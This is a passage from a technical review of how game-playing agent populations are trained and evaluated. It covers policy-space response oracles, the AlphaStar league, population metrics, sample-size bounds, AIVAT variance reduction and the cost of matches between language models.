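| The same with a network that works at two speeds | 37 |

The population helped and made the adjustable rewards possible, but the network's design accounts for the largest single increase. This test measures navigation and teamwork but not competition.

Copying the agents with the highest ratings can also discard useful opponents. An agent may be the only one that beats the population's strongest member and still have a low rating because it loses to everyone else. Population-based training would probably overwrite this agent, even though it exposes a weakness that the others need to fix. Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping the population diverse as one of the method's limitations.

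### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot and colleagues avoid this by keeping every agent and adding new ones designed to beat the current mixture. Their method, policy-space response oracles, appeared in the same study as the cross-play comparisons in laser tag. ("Oracle" is the technical name for any procedure that returns a best response.) It repeats a short loop:

1. Start with one policy for each player, usually one that acts at random.
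2. Play the agents against each other and record the average results in a payoff table.
3. Find an equilibrium of the table, which gives each current agent a probability.
4. Train a new agent by reinforcement learning against frozen opponents drawn with those probabilities.
5. Add the new agent to the population and return to step 2, stopping when a new agent no longer gains anything.

Suppose the population in rock-paper-scissors starts with a single agent that always plays rock. In the first round, the table has one cell and the equilibrium is to play rock with probability 1. Against rock, paper earns +1 and scissors −1, so the new agent plays paper.

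In the second round, the table contains rock and paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium puts all its weight on paper, and the best response is scissors. Once scissors is added, the equilibrium plays rock, paper and scissors one third of the time each. No reply earns more than 0 against that mixture, so the method stops.

The method had to find every move in the game, which is the worst case. Lanctot and colleagues point to evidence that the equilibria of many longer games need only a small share of the available strategies.

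Step 3 can use alternatives to a Nash equilibrium. If each new agent trains only against the latest one, the sequence in rock-paper-scissors cycles through rock, paper and scissors forever. Giving all earlier agents equal weight produces fictitious play, a classic method. With this method, the second round adds a duplicate, because paper is the best response to half rock and half paper. Other researchers have used α-Rank for this step.

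Equilibrium weights also have a disadvantage, because an agent trained only against the equilibrium mixture learns nothing about opponents outside it and may play badly against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore guarantee every earlier agent a minimum share of the training games.

In their laser tag experiments, broader training with a parallel version of policy-space response oracles reduced the share of reward that agents lost when paired with an agent from another run. The loss fell from 34% to 6% on the first map and from 72% to 15% on the third. On the third map, the average score with unfamiliar agents rose from 5.7 to 15.9, while the score with familiar ones fell slightly, from 20.2 to 18.7. In the pathfinding game, where unfamiliar partners had never been a problem, the new method lowered the average score from 109 to 90.

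### The AlphaStar league

The StarCraft II program AlphaStar was trained in a population of agents with different roles. Training began with imitation of human games, which produced an agent that beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time, according to DeepMind (2019). This agent was then the starting point for a league of agents that learned by playing each other.

StarCraft II has three playable races. As *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes it, the league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race, making twelve learners in all. Frozen copies from earlier in training stayed in the league as opponents. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains how the roles differ:

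| Role | Opponents | When copies join the league | Reset to an earlier state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Main agents and the whole league | Throughout training | No |
| Main exploiter | Main agents only | After a high win rate or a set amount of training | Every time a copy joins |
| League exploiter | The whole league | After a high win rate | Sometimes |

Only the main agents had to play well overall. A main exploiter could specialise in one unusual attack, such as an early rush, even if it lost to most of the league. Its frozen copy remained as an opponent until the main agent learned to deal with it. After the reset, the exploiter looked for another weakness.

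The league chose opponents by prioritised fictitious self-play. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) contrasts this rule with ordinary fictitious play, which gives all earlier opponents equal weight. In the simplest version, the chance of meeting an opponent is proportional to how often it beats the main agent. If three opponents beat the main agent in 60%, 30% and 10% of games, they appear in the same percentages of its matches. An opponent that never wins is no longer chosen, which saves computation, but the agent may slowly forget how to beat it.

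In league training, the main agent has a different aim from an agent trained by policy-space response oracles. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023), which describes league training for simulated football, points out that the main agent has to beat every agent in the population, including those with no weight in the equilibrium.

DeepMind measured progress inside and outside the league. Wellman and colleagues note that the developers tracked the equilibrium of the agents' payoff table over many rounds of training. If recent agents hold most of the equilibrium's weight, newer strategies have replaced older ones. If old agents regain weight, the newer ones may have forgotten something or the population may be cycling. DeepMind also used an equilibrium mixture of agents in its early matches against professionals.

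*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that AlphaStar, tested outside its league in online games against people, reached Grandmaster level with all three races and rated above 99.8% of officially ranked players. This is strong evidence of general skill, because those players had no part in the league's ratings. It is weaker evidence of how AlphaStar would perform against opponents who have time to study it. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later gave exploiters specific goals and found that they were much better at spotting weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters, so the original league probably left some weaknesses undiscovered.

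### Neural Population Learning

Policy-space response oracles usually train each new agent as a separate network. Lanctot and colleagues note that an agent starting from scratch may have to relearn much of the basic behaviour that earlier agents had learned.

Neural Population Learning, as Gemp and colleagues describe it, uses one network to represent every member of a population, with an extra input that selects which member it plays as. All the members train at the same time, each against its own mixture of the others. Because they share weights, a skill that one member learns can help the rest. The method can still converge to a Nash equilibrium, and at that point it keeps only a sequence of exact best responses, with no redundant agents. In rock-paper-scissors, that sequence could be rock, paper and scissors.

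Earlier evaluation results go out of date because every member of the population can keep changing, whereas in policy-space response oracles finished agents stay frozen, so a result in the payoff table remains valid. Shared weights may also give all the members the same blind spot, which matches between them would not reveal.

### Measuring a whole population

Averaging the agents' ratings is a poor way to judge these methods, because their populations include old and specialised agents by design. Researchers instead use several measures of the population as a whole.

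Relative population performance compares two populations, P and Q. The evaluator fills a payoff table A with the results of P's agents against Q's, and finds the equilibrium in which each side chooses the best mixture of its own agents. The measure is the average payoff to P:

v(P, Q) = Σᵢⱼ pᵢ Aᵢⱼ qⱼ

If P contains rock and paper and Q contains rock and scissors, P does best by playing rock two thirds of the time and paper one third. It then earns an average of 1/3 per game whatever Q does. Adding copies or useless agents to a population doesn't affect the result, since the population can give them no weight.

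This measure can still produce a cycle. A population of rock and scissors beats one of paper and scissors by 1/3, the paper and scissors population beats one of rock and paper by 1/3, and the rock and paper population beats the first. A higher score against one rival population therefore doesn't guarantee a higher score against another.

Effective diversity measures how much the strongest agents in one population differ in whom they beat:

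d(P) = Σᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ max(Aᵢⱼ, 0)

where p is now the equilibrium of the population's own table. With rock, paper and scissors, there are three winning pairs, each with a probability of 1/9, so the diversity is 1/3. With only rock and paper, the equilibrium is all paper and the diversity is 0. Again, extra copies change nothing. But the measure also drops to 0 as soon as one agent beats all the others, even if the others play in many different styles that would be useful for training.

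Effective diversity can also depend on which equilibrium is chosen. Suppose the population contains rock, paper, scissors and an agent that chooses among them at random. Playing only the random agent is an equilibrium with a diversity of 0. Playing rock, paper and scissors equally is also an equilibrium, with a diversity of 1/3. The equilibrium with the highest entropy gives all four agents equal weight and has a diversity of 0.19.

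The third measure is the regret of the population's equilibrium in the full game, which is the most a player could gain by switching to any strategy the rules allow. The full game is used because the equilibrium's regret inside the payoff table is zero by definition. In a two-player zero-sum game, full-game regret is closely related to exploitability.

Regret can rise while a population grows. Wellman and colleagues give an example with four strategies, in which the payoffs to the row player are:

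| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strategy 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Strategy 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Strategy 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

If a researcher adds the strategies in numerical order, each new one becomes the equilibrium of the table and earns more than the last. Yet the gain from switching to strategy 4 rises from 3 to 4 to 5, and the regret falls to zero only when the researcher adds strategy 4. A method that added exact best responses would avoid the problem here by finding strategy 4 at once. In general, a step is not guaranteed to bring the population closer to equilibrium.

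### How the solver can change the ranking

A population is only a set of agents, so the evaluator needs a rule for combining them before it can play a game or have a regret. This rule is the solver. The populations from the rock-paper-scissors example have these regrets under three solvers, alongside a rival method that produced a single agent:

| Population | Equilibrium of its own table | Equal weights | Mixture with the lowest regret |
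|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rock and paper | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Rock, paper and scissors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One agent playing rock 60%, paper 20%, scissors 20% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

After the first round, the equilibrium solver plays only paper, which loses every game to scissors. Mixing one third rock with two thirds paper limits the loss to 1/3. The rival method therefore beats the two-agent population under the equilibrium and equal-weights solvers but loses to it under the last solver.

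Wellman and colleagues report that some earlier comparisons used a different solver for each training method, typically Nash equilibrium for one and equal weights for fictitious play. The reported gap then reflects both how good the agents are and how well the solver combines them. They recommend using the same solver for every population. The mixture with the lowest regret is a good choice when it can be computed, because it measures the best that each population could do. But researchers who trained new agents against that mixture found that other training targets sometimes worked better.

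Which method does better can also depend on the measure. In Leduc poker, Lanctot and colleagues compared policy-space response oracles with neural fictitious self-play, another method that approximates equilibrium. Neural fictitious self-play ended up closer to equilibrium, but agents trained with policy-space response oracles earned more against a set of fixed opponents. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that these agents had learned to recognise and exploit mistakes by training against a range of opponents.

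### Ratings inside a closed population

A population that supplies both the training opponents and the test opponents can give a misleading picture of progress. Suppose three styles of play form a cycle in which each beats the next 90% of the time, and each new agent learns the style that beats the previous one. If each agent were tested only against its predecessor, it would appear to gain 382 Elo points every time. After nine generations, the newest agent would be rated about 3,400 points above the first, although both use the same style.

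Playing every agent against all the others would expose this cycle, but not a weakness that all the agents share. After one round of the rock-paper-scissors example, paper wins every game against rock, the only other agent, but is still as exploitable as rock. Comparing populations from separate training runs helps only partly, because both populations can have the same weakness. If both runs have found only rock and paper, their relative performance is 0, even though scissors beats the equilibrium of each.

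A rating based only on games within the population can also hide real progress. Each Elo update adds to one agent's rating the points it subtracts from another's, so the average in a fixed population stays the same even if every member improves. The Capture the Flag agents' progress was visible because their evaluation games included scripted bots and people.

Hennes and colleagues report one of the clearest cases of a population failing against outsiders. They trained neural networks with standard policy-space response oracles and tested the resulting mixture on the 43 rock-paper-scissors programs. It lost an average of 109 points per match, where random play would break even, and lost 423 to the program that beat it most heavily. In repeated Leduc poker, it averaged a profit of 13 against three test opponents, while a near-equilibrium program averaged 40.

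These figures show that repeatedly training agents to beat earlier ones isn't enough to produce good general play, but they don't establish that the networks' ratings rose inside their own population in the meantime. The networks were also the baseline for a competing method, although Hennes and colleagues searched for good settings.

*TStarBot-X* reports a related problem from an attempt to rebuild AlphaStar's league with fewer resources. The agent kept improving during league training, but the diversity and strength of the league as a whole remained very limited. KataGo had a similar problem at a much higher level. It became stronger than any professional mainly by playing itself, but still lost to an attacker that amateurs could beat.

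In Capture the Flag, AlphaStar and the laser tag experiments, by contrast, training within a population improved results with outsiders. Capture the Flag changed the map every game, AlphaStar started from human play and used exploiters, and the laser tag agents met a broad mixture of earlier policies. These differences may explain why the populations generalised, but none of the studies isolates them well enough to be sure. Each study also tested its agents with players from outside the training population, which made the improvement visible.

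### Populations of programs written by language models

In 2025 and 2026, researchers began replacing the reinforcement learning step with a language model. LLM-PSRO, demonstrated by Bachrach and colleagues in 2025, has a language model write several programs that respond to the current population, then keeps the best one. Hennes and colleagues point out that its developers tested the programs only against each other, so the results can't show whether they would beat other opponents. *Game of Thoughts*, by Kempinski and colleagues, uses a language model in a similar loop, but the model chooses moves directly.

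In most versions of their method, Hennes and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the code of the earlier programs, or a summary of it, before it wrote a new one. They found that showing the model the five opponents with the most weight in the equilibrium usually worked better than showing it only those whose weight passed a threshold. They attribute this to the equilibrium often putting nearly all its weight on the newest program, since a reply to that program alone tends to be too narrow.

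The most informative results against the 43 competition programs come from two versions in which the model did not revise its programs:

| Information about earlier programs | Average return | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 135 | 614 |
| Written summaries | 130 | 67 |

Information about the population hardly changed the average but cut the worst loss by almost 90%. Much of the ability to beat outsiders therefore seems to have come from the language model's existing knowledge. Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that its training data probably included strategies for rock-paper-scissors, although the model still had to combine them to respond to new opponents.

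A population of programs written by such a model is less closed than one that starts from random networks, because each new program brings in outside knowledge. This makes it harder to credit the population for good results in well-known games. The strongest single program averaged 238 points per match, which would have placed it between second and third in the competition. It combines 32 ways of predicting the opponent's next move and gives more weight to those that have recently worked, much like the winning competition programs. A game that could not have been in the model's training data would better test what the population itself contributes.

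## The cost of evaluation as agents, players and environments multiply

Every measure in the previous sections starts from match results, and the number of matches needed grows much faster than the number of agents. For example, 20 agents in a two-player game form 20 × 19/2 = 190 pairs. The 95% margin of error on a win rate near one half is 1.96 × √(0.25/n) after n games, so a margin of five percentage points takes about 385 games per pair, or about 73,000 games for all 190 pairs.

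Extra players are far more expensive than extra agents. If the seats are interchangeable, a line-up depends only on how many copies of each agent it contains. Wellman and colleagues give the number of line-ups for n players and s agents as

(n + s − 1)! / (n! (s − 1)!)

With seven players and 20 agents, there are 657,800 possible line-ups, which require about 253 million games. If the seats differ, as the countries in Diplomacy do, there are 20⁷ line-ups, or 1.28 billion.

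Training seeds and environments further multiply the amount of evaluation needed. Two runs of the same training method can produce quite different agents, so a fair comparison of methods needs several runs of each. Running each of 20 methods five times gives 100 agents, which form about 26 times as many pairs as 20 agents.

| Evaluation | Line-ups to test | Games, at 385 each | Extra games for one more agent or method |
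|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, 20 agents | 190 | 73,000 | 7,700 |
| Two players, 20 methods with five runs each | 4,950 | 1.9 million | 196,000 |
| The same in ten environments | 49,500 | 19 million | 2.0 million |
| Seven interchangeable players, 20 agents | 657,800 | 253 million | 89 million |

Evaluators can avoid most of these games, but each way of doing so relies on an assumption about the game or the agents.

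### How many games does a table need?

The figure of 385 games applies to each win rate separately. With 190 win rates, an average of nine or ten estimates would still be off by more than five points. An evaluator who wants all 190 to be within five points at once needs more games.

Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, work out how many. They first prove that if no payoff in an estimated table is off by more than ε, an equilibrium of that table is nearly an equilibrium of the true one, in the sense that no player can gain more than 2ε by changing agents. The factor of two arises because the table may overrate a player's current agent by ε and underrate the alternative by ε. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the number of games per line-up that keeps all N payoffs within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, is

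n ≥ ln(2 / (1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N))) / (2ε²)

(The formula printed in the paper leaves out the first 2, but the paper's own worked figure includes it.)

To estimate 190 win rates to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the formula requires 1,783 games per pair, or 339,000 in total. For the seven-player game, which has up to 4.6 million payoffs, it requires about 3,800 games per line-up. The number of games per line-up only roughly doubles, so most of the increase in total games comes from the number of line-ups.

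Published tables often fall well short of this standard. Tuyls and colleagues analysed three versions of AlphaGo that had played between 63 and 133 games per pair. With ε at 0.15, they could be only 78% confident in a result that still allowed a rival to gain up to 0.3 in win rate, and so to beat the supposed equilibrium agent up to 80% of the time. In a version of Leduc poker where payoffs ranged from −13 to 13, the table used 100 games per line-up, but a 95% guarantee with an error of 0.05 would have taken 886,000.

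These bounds assume that results vary as much as possible. Results vary little when one side nearly always wins, so such pairings need fewer games. Wellman and colleagues describe a bound that uses the variance. If the favourite wins at least 95% of games in every pairing, this bound requires about a quarter as many games for an error of 0.05.

Resampling can give a more realistic estimate of error after the games are over. The evaluator draws new payoff tables at random from the recorded results and checks how much the conclusions change. In a small auction game with 20 simulations per line-up, the variance-based bound allowed payoff errors of up to 5.63. The resampling estimate, with 95% confidence, was that no player could gain more than 0.72 by leaving the estimated equilibrium, and the true figure was 0.01. Wellman and colleagues acknowledge that this example may have been somewhat lucky.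 Resampling also offers no guarantee, because it relies on the recorded games representing the full range of possible results.

### Choosing which matches to play

Playing every line-up equally often wastes games on comparisons that are already clear. Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, choose matches as the results come in. They use α-Rank with a very large α, which needs to know only whether a player gains or loses by switching agents, not by how much. Their method works as follows:

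1. List all pairs of line-ups that differ in one player's agent.
2. Play a game with a line-up from a comparison that is still open, and update the confidence interval for its payoffs.
3. Close a comparison when the two intervals for the switching player no longer overlap.
4. Stop when no comparisons are left, and compute the ranking.

The number of games the method needs depends mainly on the smallest gap between two payoffs. If that gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, the bound on the number of games rises more than a hundredfold. If two payoffs are equal, the method may never stop.

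In randomly generated two-player games without very close comparisons, versions with less strict intervals needed roughly a tenth as many games as the others and still made few errors. A table of ten simulated soccer agents was harder. It required 900 comparisons, and the strict versions used their entire budget of 100,000 games. Some of these strict versions made more mistakes when Rowland and colleagues demanded higher confidence, because they used most of the budget on a few close comparisons and hardly tested the rest.

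An evaluator who only wants to find a stable line-up can skip far more. To check whether seven copies of agent A form an equilibrium among 20 agents, the evaluator needs to test only 20 of the 657,800 line-ups, namely the original and the 19 in which one player switches to another agent. Wellman and colleagues describe a search that repeatedly picks the line-up with the smallest known gain from switching and tests another switch from it. The search typically confirms a nearly stable line-up after testing a small fraction of the table.

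In a two-player game with 20 strategies per side, 39 of the 400 cells in the payoff table are enough to find an approximate equilibrium, in which a player could still gain up to half of the payoff range by switching strategies. Finding an exact equilibrium can require every cell.

### Filling in the missing results

Another approach is to predict the results of untested pairings from tested ones. If Elo's assumption that rating gaps add up were exactly right, 20 agents would need only 19 pairings instead of 190. Each agent would play the same reference agent, and the gap between any two agents would be the difference between their gaps to the reference. This can fail badly, as it does for the three Go programs discussed earlier. With Zen as the reference, the method predicts that the policy version of AlphaGo, which always beat Zen, would easily beat the value version, which usually lost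 to Zen. But the value version won 70% of their games.

Low-rank completion relaxes the assumption. A table has rank r if every row is a weighted sum of the same r basic rows, so a low rank means that a few patterns explain all the results. Elo's table of rating gaps has rank two. *Active Algorithms For Preference Learning Problems with Multiple Populations* (2016) shows how to recover a low-rank table exactly from a well-chosen set of entries, whose number grows in proportion to the number of agents times the rank. For 1,000 agents and a rank of four, the method needs some fixed multiple of 4,000 entries, while the full table has 499,500 pairings. The result assumes entries without noise, but a real win rate takes many games to estimate.

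In *Estimating α-Rank from A Few Entries with Low Rank Matrix Completion*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2021) apply low-rank matrix completion to α-Rank, reasoning that agents with similar skills may get similar payoffs against others. Bertrand and colleagues successfully predicted hidden results from a few numbers per agent, which is some evidence that real tables have this kind of structure.

Completion is most likely to fail for the agents that an evaluator most needs to find. For example, the adversary that beat KataGo lost to amateurs. A model fitted only to those losses would have predicted that KataGo would always beat the adversary, and an evaluator who trusted that prediction would never have run the match.

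### Merging players and predicting payoffs

In games with many interchangeable players, an evaluator can let one player stand for several. Wellman and colleagues describe one method for doing this, deviation-preserving reduction, as reasonably accurate across a range of games. It replaces a game of n players with a smaller game of p players. From each player's point of view, that player controls one seat in the original game and each of the others controls (n − 1)/(p − 1) seats.

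For example, reducing seven players to three means testing agent A alongside three copies of B and three copies of C. With 20 agents, this cuts the number of seven-player line-ups to test from 657,800 to 4,200, and the number of games from 253 million to 1.6 million.

Keeping one seat separate is important because it lets a single player change strategy alone. An older method divided all the seats evenly among the players in the small game, so a player who changed strategy moved a whole block of seats at once. On a crowded road, one driver who changes route barely affects the traffic, but if a third of all drivers changed together, they could remove the reason for switching. With the separate seat, everyone using the same agent is an equilibrium of the small game exactly when it is an equilibrium of the full game.

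In one study of financial markets, Brinkman modelled up to 216 traders with four or six players. With six, one player stands for a single trader and each of the other five stands for 43. Brinkman checked the results against the full game and found that the error was small compared with the normal variation between simulations. The method is riskier for a game like Diplomacy, where alliances matter, because three copies of one agent may cooperate in ways that three different agents would not.

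A learned payoff model predicts the result of a line-up from its composition. Wellman and colleagues illustrate this with a three-player auction in which a single number sets each player's bidding strategy. They estimate how a player using 0.4 would do against two players using 0.3 by averaging the known results for 0.3 and 0.5. The estimate is 47.85, about 5% below the simulated value of 50.48, and requires no extra games. The method works here because 0.4 lies between two tested strategies, but no similar number places one neural network between two others.

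### Removing luck from the results

Some evaluations need many games mainly because luck hides the difference in skill. The poker program Claudico lost to four professionals by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin. The match lasted seven days and 80,000 hands, yet *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes the result as only on the edge of statistical significance.

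The method estimates how much of a player's result was due to luck and subtracts it. Suppose a player gets a good card and a bad card equally often, wins 12 chips with the good card and loses 7 with the bad one. The average is +2.5. If the evaluator guesses that the good card is worth +10 and the bad card −10, subtracting those values leaves +2 and +3. These results still average +2.5 but vary much less, so fewer hands are needed to estimate the average. A poorer guess of +6 and −6 leaves +6 and −1, which vary more but also average +2.5, so a bad guess makes the method less useful without biasing the result.

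An earlier method, MIVAT, applied this correction to the cards. AIVAT adds two improvements, both of which require knowing the action probabilities of at least one player. It treats that player's own random choices as luck too, so a bluff that happened to come at a good moment doesn't count as skill. It also averages over all the private cards the player might have held, since the opponent couldn't see them and would have acted the same way. The corrected result of a hand is

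average result over the possible private cards + Σ (estimated value before a choice − estimated value after it)

where the sum covers the deals and the known player's choices.

Burch and colleagues report that AIVAT can cut the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that AIVAT lowered the standard deviation by 68% in a million games of no-limit hold'em that a program played against itself. The two results are consistent, because the number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so a 68% reduction leaves about a tenth as many hands to play (0.32² ≈ 0.10).

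The saving in hands is smaller when only the card probabilities are known. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, cite reductions in standard deviation from MIVAT of up to 62% in two-player limit poker, 23% in two-player no-limit poker and 18% in six-player limit poker. These correspond to about 86%, 41% and 33% fewer hands for the same precision.

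Kim and Sandholm also show how to abuse the method. The proof that it is unbiased assumes that the evaluator chose the estimated values before seeing the data. They fitted the values afterwards to 10,000 hands that the program Pluribus had played against professionals. One fit showed all 14 players, including Pluribus, winning more than 2 big blinds per hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. Of the other fits, some showed Pluribus winning and others showed it losing, each with overwhelming statistical significance. An evaluator should therefore choose the values in advance and preferably publish them.

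Their extension gives less weight to hands whose corrected result is uncertain. It cut the number of hands needed by up to 43% but can introduce some bias.

The same principle works outside poker. Wellman and colleagues report that correcting for consumer demand cut the simulation needed by up to 50% in a simulated supply chain where each game took seven hours of processor time.

### Active evaluation

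With several tasks, the evaluator also has to decide which task to test next. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot and colleagues compare ranking methods by how quickly they rank the agents correctly. In each round, a method chooses a task and two agents, receives one noisy score for each agent and updates its ranking.

The first test used eight artificial agents and 50 artificial tasks. The researchers generated a true ranking of the agents, then randomly varied it to give each task its own ranking. Average scores ranged from 0 to 100, and individual scores varied around them with a standard deviation of 20. The second test simulated eight agents' scores on 57 Atari games, using published averages and standard deviations. The Atari data has no known true ranking, so the researchers used the ranking that disagrees least with those in the individual games.

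The table shows the average error over 10,000 rounds when the aim is to find the top three agents. The error is a weighted average of the share of the true top three that the method misses (weight 5/7) and the share of pairs among those three that it puts in the wrong order (weight 2/7).

| Method | Artificial tasks that mostly agree | Artificial tasks that agree less | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of scores | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 |
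| Average, with more tests of promising agents | 0.003 | 0.046 | 0.242 |
| Choosing a representative set of tasks | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.045 |
| Elo | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.019 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.285 | 0.241 |

Elo did well in all three tests but was never the best. Plain averaging was among the best methods on artificial tasks that ranked the agents in mostly the same order, but among the worst on Atari, even with rescaled scores. Soft Condorcet Optimization, which fits ratings to the order of the agents instead of their scores, had the lowest error on Atari, 42% below Elo's.

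That win is less impressive because the assumed true ranking for Atari favours Soft Condorcet Optimization. That ranking minimises disagreements with the individual games, and the method minimises a smooth version of the same quantity. A method based on average scores would have looked better if average scores had defined the true ranking.

Assuming one true ranking also puts Nash averaging at a disadvantage, because the hard tasks it favours may rank the agents very differently from the other tasks. In 15 of the 57 Atari games, at least eight of the 28 pairs of agents are in the opposite order from the assumed true ranking. Nash averaging was not designed to find the consensus ranking, and its poor score shows that it does so slowly.

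Lanctot and colleagues also tested a way to run Nash averaging without first completing the table. One learning procedure selects agents and another selects tasks, and each gradually shifts towards the choices that would have done better so far. Their average choices approach an equilibrium, and the error halves when the number of samples quadruples. In principle, each procedure needs to store only one number per choice, so eight agents and 57 games would take 65 numbers instead of 456. The version in the study also kept running averages for the table. When the researchers added near-copies of the artificial agents, this version had an average error of 0.019, compared with 0.178 for repeatedly solving the table collected so far. But the same approach tripled the error of maximal lotteries on Atari, from 0.043 to 0.135.

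The study provides less evidence about choosing opponents, because its agents faced tasks and never each other, so no result depended on how a co-player behaved. Most of the methods also chose their tasks and agents at random, so the comparison mainly shows how well they use limited data, not how much an evaluator could save by choosing matches carefully.

### Weaknesses that depend on both opponent and environment

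Testing an agent with many opponents on one map, and then with one opponent on many maps, leaves most combinations of opponent and map untested. With 50 opponents and 1,000 maps, the two tests cover 1,049 of 50,000 combinations. Professional testers found a strategy against the Capture the Flag agents that exploited a weakness to a particular combination of opponent and map, because the strategy depended on knowing the map.

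Even complete averages can point to the wrong place. Suppose an agent loses this share of its games:

| | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Opponent B | 0% | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| Opponent C | 20% | 50% | 0% | 23% |
| Average | 20% | 30% | 43% | |

Opponent A is the hardest opponent on average, and map 3 is the hardest map. An evaluator who tests the agent only against A on map 3 finds a loss rate of 40% and misses the 90% loss rate against opponent B.

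MAESTRO, a training method that Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches for such pairs in two-player zero-sum games. It keeps earlier versions of the learning agent as opponents, each with its own collection of difficult environments. It favours pairs with high regret, meaning a large gap between the agent's result and an estimate of the best possible one. In the example, map 3 would be in B's collection even if it were easy against everyone else. In tests on laser tag and car racing, MAESTRO's agents did better than those from methods that varied opponents and environments separately.

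MADRID applies a related search to trained agents. It looks for difficult starting positions in simulated football and compares the agent's play with that of several reference programs. It exposed serious tactical mistakes by TiZero, a program trained for 45 days. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that, in the cooperative game Overcooked, agents that had practised with varied partners in a single kitchen failed in new kitchens.

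A search for the combination where an agent does worst will find unlucky results as well as real weaknesses. Suppose an agent's true win rate is 80% in each of 50,000 combinations, and the evaluator plays 20 games in each. By chance alone, the agent will win half or fewer of its games in about 130 combinations. The evaluator therefore has to retest the worst cases with new games before reporting them. Even a confirmed failure doesn't show how often the agent would meet that combination in use.

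Learned payoff models can reduce the data needed here too. Wellman and colleagues describe work by Gatchel and Wiedenbeck that trains one model for a family of games, with features of the environment as inputs. This model needs less data than separate models for each environment, but it may smooth over the isolated failures that a joint search is meant to find.

### The price of matches between language models

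A conventional game program can play thousands of games cheaply, but a language model may write a long chain of reasoning before every move. Suppose a chess game has 40 moves per side, each move takes 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for), and a million tokens cost $10. One game would then cost $4. The full table for 20 models would cost about $290,000, and adding another model would cost $31,000. At the same price per game, the seven-player table would cost about a billion dollars.

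Even tests in which models don't play each other are expensive. Lanctot and colleagues note that a full evaluation on HELM can cost thousands of dollars.

Current leaderboards therefore use far fewer games. Gemini 4 Carbon played 13 games on chessbenchllm, which left an interval of about 205 points either way. Narrowing that to 50 points would take roughly 220 games, if the interval shrinks with the square root of the number of games. Game Arena plans a hundred matches per pair of models, which gives a margin of about ten percentage points on each win rate. With 20 models and ten games, that would take 190,000 matches. The 38,000 TextArena matches mentioned earlier covered 57 models and 30 games, which averages less than one match per pair of models in each game if every match had two players.

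Such sparse results can support a rating only if the rating system correctly predicts the missing ones, so language-model leaderboards depend heavily on assumptions like Elo's. To reveal a cycle among the leading models, a leaderboard would have to concentrate many matches on a few pairs.

Variance reduction is also harder to apply. AIVAT needs the probability of each action, and evaluators usually can't tell how likely a commercial model was to choose a different move if its reasoning had gone differently. They can still correct for known luck, such as the cards in poker, and have both models play the same setup from each side.

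Evaluators save the most by having a model write a program that plays the game, as Chirra and colleagues did for Hanabi and Overcooked. The evaluator pays for the model once, and the program can then play any number of matches at almost no cost. This method measures how well a model designs a strategy in advance, which may differ from how well it responds to an opponent move by move.
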